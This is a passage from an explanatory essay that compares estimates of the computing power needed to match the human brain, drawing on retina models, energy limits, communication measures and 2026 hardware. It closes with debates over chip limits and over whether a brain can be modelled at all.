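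In an informal poll at a workshop Sandberg and Bostrom held in 2007, participants generally favoured the second to fourth rows, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two thought a coarser simulation might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need to track protein complexes, although later ones could leave them out once people knew which details mattered. The poll is weak evidence because it sampled enthusiasts for brain emulation, and even they favoured a range spanning seven powers of ten. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects forecasts about AI, also reproduces Sandberg and Bostrom's list of other people's estimates and comments that some don't look credible even on the surface.

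Including more detail makes an estimate of the required computation more likely to be sufficient, but it can also make the estimate far too high. Carlsmith shows this by applying the method to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip whose capacity is known. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

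Neurons and synapses could be the wrong level in the same way. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables capture most of their joint activity, perhaps because single neurons are so unreliable that the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A digital computer, which has no such noise, could store each quantity once. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time. Based on this and other kinds of evidence, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. The chip example only partly supports him, because counting at the wrong level can also miss processes that the computation depends on, making the estimate too low.

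## Estimates from the retina, energy use and communication

Estimates based on counting synaptic events depend heavily on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. Researchers have tried to avoid that question by scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, calculating how many operations the brain's energy supply allows, or comparing how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith puts most weight on his synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and uses the other methods mainly to check whether that range is badly wrong.

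### Scaling up from the retina

Biologists understand the retina better than almost any other neural tissue. It is a thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Some of the cells respond to light, others process their signals, and about a million ganglion cells send the results to the rest of the brain through the optic nerve.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He assumed that each ganglion cell reports on edges or motion in one small patch of the image, and that the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take:

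10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He concedes this is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He has in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each cell.

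Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that share of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody has measured the share. If Deep Blue had needed a hundredth of the computing power, one three-thousandth would have sounded plausible too.

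Even the ratio of 100,000 is doubtful. Rahul Sarpeshkar gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which makes its volume 400 cubic millimetres. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times larger, and Moravec's method would give about 4 × 10^12. Anders Sandberg prefers to scale by the number of neurons, because he thinks the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume. Moravec replies that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

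The retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to huge changes in brightness, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump. Moravec's estimate of 10^9 therefore omits these functions, though nobody knows how much computation they would take.

More recent models of the retina need far more computation. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, not far below the cells' reliability of 0.8. The network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOPs to predict one cell's output for one second, but most of this computation is in early layers that many cells can share. Carlsmith assumes that 2,500 cells share them, which reduces the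 figure to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment shared them, the figure would be about 200 times higher. Batty and colleagues' 2017 model of primate cells takes about 10^5 FLOPs per cell for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina if the cells share no computation.

| Basis for scaling up | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander model's 10^13 | From the primate model's 10^14 |
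|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The newer models perform a harder task than Moravec's programs, because they predict when cells fire and not just where the edges are. They may also use far more computation than the task requires. An image-recognition network can process ten colour images a second, each 224 pixels square, with about 10^10 FLOP/s, detecting edges along the way. The salamander model uses twice as much on a black-and-white patch 50 pixels square. Carlsmith treats these models as weak evidence that his synapse-based range is too low. That seems fair, since nobody has yet shown how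 small a network could do the same job.

All these figures also assume that the retina is typical of the brain. It learns less than the cortex does, its cells have fewer connections, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. These differences suggest that the rest of the brain needs more computation for its size. Moravec argues instead that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue, because vision is so important to survival. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that scaling up from the retina was reasonable.

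### Image recognition and the visual cortex

A similar method scales up from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five predictions include the right answer about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. The network uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed would take about 10^10 FLOP/s.

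To turn this into a figure for the whole brain, Carlsmith needs to know what share of the brain does the same task and how much more computation the network would need to match a person. It would need more because people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unusual pictures. In his middle case, recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's, and a fully human-level network would need 100 times as much computation. The total is then 10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001, or 10^15 FLOP/s, if the share is 0.1%, and 10^16 if it is 0.01%. More extreme assumptions give totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

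Carlsmith admits that he more or less made these inputs up. The comparison has some basis, because networks trained to recognise images are also among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex. Cadena and colleagues used one to explain about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in the monkey primary visual cortex. But they had to discard nearly half of the 307 neurons they recorded, because the image accounted for too little of their activity. In mice, the same region also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze.

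It may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex such a network replaces. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The totals also depend heavily on the choice of task. A network that also locates each object in the picture takes about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, and starting from it would raise every total accordingly.

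Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, used the same method with speech recognition and translation and got 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. His estimates also depend on how much of the brain each task uses, which is hard to determine. Multiplying two long numbers takes a person's whole attention but only one computer operation, so scaling up from arithmetic would give a figure that is far too low. Vision and speech are fairer tests because brains evolved to do them well.

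### The energy needed to erase a bit

Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. The computer therefore has to release at least this much heat:

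E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain releases its heat into blood and tissue at about 310 kelvin, so erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. With 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This limit is generous because perhaps 25% to 40% of the energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling.

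Sandberg's published figure, from 2016, is 1.6 × 10^22, more than twice as high. The same calculation appears in his blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI*, which states the formula correctly but gives the energy needed to erase a bit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. Multiplying kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm gives that number, so the higher figure looks like a mistake.

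The limit on FLOP/s depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. In a 2011 comparison of multiplier designs, the most efficient erased 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

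These conversions apply to a computer that does ordinary arithmetic, which the brain doesn't do. Carlsmith returns to his example of replacing an old bridge with a brick one. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough, but if it is steel, you can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks you would need.

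### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing makes this problem worse. An operation is reversible if you can work out its inputs from its outputs. Adding 5 and 3 to get 8 is irreversible, because 8 could also come from 6 and 2. If the computer keeps the 5 alongside the 8, it can recover the 3, so it has erased nothing and Landauer's principle sets no minimum for the energy it uses. In theory a computer can do any calculation this way, with a modest increase in time and memory. A brain that used reversible operations could do far more than 7 × 10^21 of them a second.

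Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, shows how much this could matter for anything resembling a neural network. A network's units mostly multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, and a suitable physical device could do this reversibly. Only the last step, when each unit switches on or off, has to erase information. If a unit has 1,000 inputs and erases one bit each time it switches, a digital computer needs about 2,000 FLOPs to imitate each switch. If a brain consisted of such units and reached the Landauer limit, imitating it could take 10^25 FLOP/s.

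The principle therefore puts a much firmer limit on the brain's own operations than on the computation needed to simulate them. Any brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase no more than 7 × 10^21 bits per second, regardless of how it works. But a sealed glass of water at room temperature uses no energy, and simulating the motion of its molecules for one second would take far more arithmetic than all the world's computers could do in that time.

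The energy limit implies a limit on FLOP/s only if the brain's components are far less efficient than this, and there is good evidence that they are. In his post, Sandberg estimates that one spike crossing a synapse uses about 10^-14 joules, over three million times the Landauer minimum for erasing a bit. If imitating that event takes 100 FLOPs, or even 10,000, the brain uses far more than the Landauer minimum for each of those FLOPs. Paul Christiano makes a similar argument from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second, and he is very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. This would put the limit at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

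Most of the physicists Carlsmith consulted expected the true requirement to be well below the Landauer figure. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel points out that cell maintenance and other processes unrelated to computation produce most of the brain's entropy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was less sure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020), he suggests that chemical reactions close to equilibrium might do something useful with less energy than the Landauer limit. Nobody has found such a process doing a significant share of the brain's work, but it would have to be ruled out before the Landauer figure could be treated as a strict upper limit.

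People still disagree about how close the brain comes to the physical limits. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues from the energy needed for wiring, applying a Landauer-type minimum to each short length of wire or axon. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects to the essay's figure of about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication done with analogue signals. It calculates that a digital device could in principle do the same multiplication with less than 0.32 electronvolts. The reply is right that the minimum energy for one way of computing does not apply to every other way.

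*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses a model of the brain to estimate its capacity at 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The Landauer minimum for the top of that range depends on the precision assumed for each operation. With 8-bit numbers, it is 0.3 watts, about a tenth of the roughly 3 watts that the study estimates the brain uses for computing and communication. With 64-bit numbers, each operation erases 128 bits and the minimum is 2.37 watts, which would put the brain very near the limit, but neurons are far less precise than that.

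Tkachenko also estimates a range for the brain itself. Using 10 watts instead of 20, he calculates a maximum of 3 × 10^21 bits per second. His minimum is 10^12 bits per second, which assumes 10^11 neurons that each change state ten times a second. He considers both extremes unrealistic and expects the true figure to lie between 10^15 and 10^19. The maximum follows from physics, but the narrower range is a judgement, which he supports by noting that earlier estimates fall within it. The range is in bits per second, which do not convert to FLOP/s at any fixed rate.

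### Communication between neurons

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving information between their parts than doing arithmetic. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals and are easier to count than any operations inside cells. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains with computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS).

The measure comes from a test for supercomputers. The computer receives a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and explores it outwards from a starting point. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). In a brain, the points are neurons, the edges are synapses, and a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one edge. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and gets 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

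AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that all of them performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Its *Brain performance in FLOPS* calculates that the human brain performs roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s if the same ratio holds for brains. AI Impacts has not investigated whether it does.

There is little reason to think so. The ratio depends on how engineers built those eight machines, and it changes as chips change. Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than communication speed, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) identifies memory bandwidth and the links between processors as the main bottlenecks in simulating neurons. Repeating the calculation with machines that do more arithmetic per edge would give a higher figure for the same brain. The TEPS figure is more useful by itself, as a rough minimum for the communication a computer would need to simulate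 every spike at every synapse.

Comparing the brain with a single chip has the same weakness, because the answer changes by a factor of thousands depending on which resource one compares. Christiano estimates that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. Nvidia's V100 chip moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory, and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. If evolution was about as good at designing for computation as for communication, the brain should need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would fill the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith has not checked these figures and thinks the approach needs more work.

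### How far the methods agree

Many of these estimates overlap with the synapse-based range, but they are not fully independent of it. The TEPS estimate is the least independent, because it starts from the same count of spikes crossing synapses. It works out to 500 to 600 FLOPs for each of these spikes, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The visual cortex estimates use a different kind of evidence, but Carlsmith chose their most important inputs and could have chosen others. Moravec's calculation is more independent, since it relies on robot vision and the size of the retina. The Landauer limit requires no assumptions about neurons, but turning it into a limit on FLOP/s requires arguments about how wasteful neurons are.

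Several of the higher estimates may also be too high for the same reason. They come from deep networks fitted to the behaviour of cells, namely the retinal models and the network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate a rat neuron. People built these networks to predict accurately, not to save computation, so the networks may be much larger than necessary.

Recent papers have mostly reused the older figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says that there is no canonical figure. It uses its figure as a unit for comparing amounts of computing, and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind. Neither paper adds much evidence that its figure is right.

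Carlsmith judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgements after speaking to more than 30 experts, and he warns that those experts may have been more sympathetic than most to low figures.

The claim about 10^21 has better support. Some estimates are higher, such as 2 × 10^21 based on the network that imitates a rat neuron and perhaps 10^24 for a detailed model of every neuron's dendrites. These amounts would be enough if the models are accurate, but nobody has shown that so much computation is necessary. The case for 10^15 depends more on Carlsmith's view that simple models of neurons are enough and that even they may include more detail than the brain's tasks require. If dendrites or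 learning need much more computation than he expects, 10^15 could be far too low while 10^21 would still be enough.

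## How the estimates compare with existing computers

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimated range for matching the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with two computers of the time. Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, was within the range at about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, built under a programme that cost about $1 billion, was above it at 4 × 10^17. As of late 2026, a single chip exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s, which he thinks is probably enough, and the largest AI data centres have reached 10^21.

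### Chips, supercomputers and data centres in 2026

A chip's speed in FLOP/s depends on how precise the numbers are. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, while an 8-bit number holds only one or two. Short numbers need smaller circuits and less data, so a chip can process many more of them per second. Weather models and other scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, but AI systems work well with 16 or fewer. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for adding up a neuron's inputs, so 8-bit speeds are the fairest comparison for his estimates.

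Nvidia rates the Rubin GPU, the leading AI chip of 2026, at 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 4 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers, 1.75 × 10^16 with 8-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. It also advertises 5 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Rubin chips were running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle in November, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

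The fastest supercomputer on the public ranking is LineShine, in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers on a standard test, and LineShine was still first in the November list (TOP500, 2026). El Capitan, in the United States, is second on that test but leads with 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s when the rules allow lower precision for part of the work. Fugaku is now ninth.

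The biggest AI data centres are much larger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene together have the computing power of 2.12 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to a count by the research organisation Epoch AI cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the two sites together reach about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the larger site provides at least half of that. Nvidia publishes a design for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs.

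| Machine | Precision | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| V100 chip | 16-bit | 10^14 |
| Fugaku | 64-bit | 4 × 10^17 |
| Rubin GPU | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| LineShine | 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia's design with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 8-bit | 7 × 10^20 |
| Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene together | 16-bit | about 2 × 10^21 |

Six Rubin GPUs would exceed the top of Carlsmith's range. The speeds of the two supercomputers were measured in a test, but the other figures are peak speeds, and real programs usually achieve only a fraction of them. Even so, existing computers are fast enough for every estimate up to about 10^21. Only the most detailed simulations, such as those that would track every dendrite or molecule, need more computing power than the largest sites can supply.

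### Storing and moving the synaptic weights

A computer that imitates a brain synapse by synapse also has to store the synaptic weights. The usual figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from measurements in the rat hippocampus, where researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes of synapse, and 2^4.7 is about 26. The brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would then need:

10^14 × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 6 × 10^13 bytes, or 60 terabytes

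10^15 × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 6 × 10^14 bytes, or 600 terabytes

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take about 200 to 2,000 of them to hold the weights. Even 200 GPUs could perform 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 8 bits, which is 3,500 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, so the number of GPUs needed would depend mostly on memory.

The weights alone don't record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so an uncompressed list of each synapse's receiving neuron would be about eight times as large as the weights. A programmer could shorten the list because most connections are local, and an artificial network with a regular layout barely needs one. But a copy of a particular brain's wiring could take far more memory than 60 to 600 terabytes.

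The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move in or out of memory per second. Because a chip can often do arithmetic and move data at the same time, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses the simplification that a program takes as long as the slower of the two.

Suppose a program uses each 8-bit weight it fetches from memory for only one multiplication and one addition. A Rubin GPU can fetch 1.92 × 10^13 bytes a second, which is enough data for only 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The chip can do 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. AI companies reduce this waste by answering many users at once, since the chip can apply each weight it fetches to hundreds of requests. A machine imitating one person has only one stream of thought, so it can't share weights this way.

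The number of chips needed for memory bandwidth depends on whether the program can skip inactive synapses. If it reads a weight only when a spike arrives, and stores the weights in a convenient order, about 30 Rubin GPUs have enough bandwidth even for 10^15 synapses that each receive one spike a second. Holding the weights already takes 2,000 chips, so bandwidth wouldn't require any more. If the program has to read every weight each millisecond, it needs 3,000 to 30,000 chips.

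The brain doesn't have to fetch weights because it stores them where it uses them. A synapse's strength depends on physical features such as how many receptors it has, and an arriving spike takes effect through those same receptors. The spikes still have to travel, which uses energy. A comparison in FLOP/s leaves out the time and energy an ordinary computer uses to move weights.

### The power gap

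Nvidia's 100-megawatt design allows 2,500 watts for each GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. That is 125 times the brain's 20 watts. The 200 to 2,000 GPUs that could hold the weights would use 0.5 to 5 megawatts, the same power as 25,000 to 250,000 brains.

Much of this gap comes from buying chips for their memory and not using their arithmetic capacity. The Nvidia design performs 7 × 10^12 8-bit FLOPs per joule. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule, which makes it only seven times more efficient. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, the chips already use less energy than the brain for the arithmetic, and if it takes 10^17, the brain is about 700 times more efficient. Claims that the brain is thousands of times more efficient than a computer therefore depend on an estimate of how much computation the brain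 does, or on a particular way of programming the computer.

For estimates in Carlsmith's range, the power gap affects only the cost. LineShine already draws 42 megawatts. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.5 to 5 megawatts would cost $50 to $500 an hour, which is too much for most office work but acceptable for sufficiently valuable work. The gap would become a practical barrier if the brain's tasks required a detailed model of every dendrite. At the efficiency of Nvidia's design, 10^24 FLOP/s would take about 140 gigawatts, roughly the output of 140 large nuclear reactors. Even then, the barrier would be the efficiency of present chips, since the brain does the same tasks on 20 watts.

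### Neuromorphic machines

Some engineers have tried to build hardware that works more like a brain. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and their artificial neurons exchange spikes and do little work when none arrive. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic machines. It has 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips in a box about the size of a microwave oven, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts.

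Intel compared the machine's 1.15 billion neurons to the number in an owl's brain, but also said that the machine was not meant for modelling brains. The figure is a capacity, like the amount of text a hard disk can hold. It is the number of simple units the hardware can keep track of at once. The units have no useful connections until someone supplies them, and nobody knows which connections would make them behave like an owl.

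Hala Point has about 1% as many neurons as a human brain but only 0.01% to 0.1% as many synapses, because it has about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain. Matching the brain's synapses would take roughly 800 to 8,000 such machines and 2 to 20 megawatts, which is more power than the Rubin GPUs would need to hold the same number of weights. Hala Point can still save energy on suitable tasks, because most of its circuits are inactive at any moment. But putting memory and processing together has not yet let engineers run a network of the brain's size on anything close to 20 watts.

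### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

Carlsmith finds four different things that people could mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a human brain, each with its own difficulty:

| Possible meaning | Why it is hard to give one number |
|---|---|
| The FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method | Studying a brain can show that an amount is enough, but not that less would fail |
| The FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way | Someone has to decide how brain-like, and different choices give different numbers |
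| The FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually create | The answer depends on what training and engineering can achieve |
| The FLOP/s the brain would have if one rated it like a computer | Nobody designed the brain around FLOPs, so the rating depends on which of its features one counts |

Two people can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten million without disagreeing about any fact. One might say 10^15 FLOP/s because that is probably enough to do the brain's tasks, while the other might give 10^22, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating the electrical activity in small compartments of every neuron. Dividing a Rubin GPU's 8-bit speed by the lower figure makes it "equivalent to 17 brains", but the chip can't do the work of 17 people or hold even 1% of one person's synaptic weights.

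### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both used estimates of the brain's computation to forecast machine intelligence. They extrapolated the historical growth of computing power to predict the year it would reach the brain's level.

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, which he put at 10^14 instructions per second and about 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. He was nearly right about speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, and more with shorter ones. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 1/4,000 of what he thought necessary.

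Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, 2,000 times less than he predicted. Consumer graphics cards provided more computation per dollar but still fell far short of his figure. A Rubin GPU comes close to it at 8-bit precision, but costs far more than $1,000.

In 2020 Fugaku was 4,000 times faster than Moravec's figure for the brain, but nobody could program it, or any other computer, to do the full range of a person's cognitive work. Carlsmith thinks Moravec and Kurzweil were probably estimating the computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. But to predict when machine intelligence would arrive, they needed to estimate how much computing power people would need to create such a system. Both knew that software was a separate problem. Kurzweil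 devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to it, and Moravec argued that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI", so software would improve as researchers got faster machines.

Moravec's argument has held up better than the example of Fugaku would suggest. Tim Dettmers, a specialist in efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, writes that better GPUs drove almost all innovation in AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, depended on one of the first programs for running such networks on several GPUs. Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. That date looks much less bold now than it did in 1999, even though the $1,000 computer he expected by 2020 still does not exist.

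### Whether chips are near their limits

If the pace of AI progress depends on hardware, it would slow once hardware stopped improving. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that hardware improvements are about to end because of the physical limits on moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel from memory to the circuits that use it, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. He says it would be easy to build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

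In his view, GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for AI arithmetic, and shorter numbers. Numbers have shrunk from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and he thinks shrinking them further would lose as much as it gained. He expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because each equal gain in AI performance takes exponentially more resources, he predicted that further growth of AI systems would become physically infeasible in one or two years.

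From Nvidia's V100 to its Rubin GPU, 16-bit arithmetic became about 40 times faster, and switching to 4-bit numbers raises the gain to 350 times. Memory bandwidth rose only about twentyfold and memory capacity ninefold. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that progress will end between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can no longer shrink. It puts the limit at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, and Rubin already performs 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

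Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the company Together AI, replied a week later that AI developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Full use of the same chips would make training five times faster, and using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers could make it ten times faster. Fu also pointed out that existing models were trained on older hardware, so their performance was a poor guide to what clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs would achieve.

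Fu's argument about the delay was good. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and that Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had put the number of chips at over 100,000. Huang said 400,000 more were coming. The tenfold gain is less certain, because programs that wait for data can't use all of a chip's arithmetic capacity, the problem Dettmers describes. Developers could also make this gain only once.

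So far, events have not matched Dettmers's timing. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs as its predecessor, Blackwell, and produce text at a tenth of the cost. Nvidia chose the workloads for these projections, and some of the gain comes from the rack's design, which Dettmers expected to keep improving for a while. He also warned that AI hardware could quickly lose its value, but Observer reported that Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2026 that customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

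Fu and Dettmers disagree less about the usefulness of AI than the titles of their essays suggest. Fu called his *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, but according to the notes for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both think AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. A month after his own essay, Dettmers wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text. His definition of AGI includes physical work, and he argues partly that robots learn slowly because data from the physical world is expensive. This argument doesn't apply to a machine that does only cognitive tasks.

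Existing computing power would remain even if chip development stopped. In 2015 Dettmers himself estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, over a million times the useful speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2013. The largest AI data centres now reach 10^21 FLOP/s, at least in peak speed. Dettmers also argues that human brains can't grow any larger, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and her baby's if they were bigger. That may well limit how brains can evolve, but it doesn't limit data centres, which get their energy from power stations.

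## Whether a brain can be modelled and copied

Even the fastest computer can simulate a brain only if someone supplies the equations, the numbers that go into them and the brain's starting state. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody will ever supply these, and conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think the mind is nothing more than physical processes, and unlike Penrose they don't base their argument on uncomputable physics. They object that applying the physical Church-Turing thesis to the brain assumes that a description of the brain is available. Nobody can measure everything a full physical description would cover: the forces among roughly 10^26 interacting particles, the quantum state they start in, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and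 information.

Few people would disagree about the particles. But Landgrebe and Smith think coarser descriptions fail too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
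4. Intelligent behaviour depends on the working of the whole system, so a partial model cannot reproduce it.
5. Therefore, no computer can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, energy flows in and out, the system evolves, its behaviour depends on context, and its range of possible states is not fixed. Landgrebe and Smith contrast such systems with those whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations.

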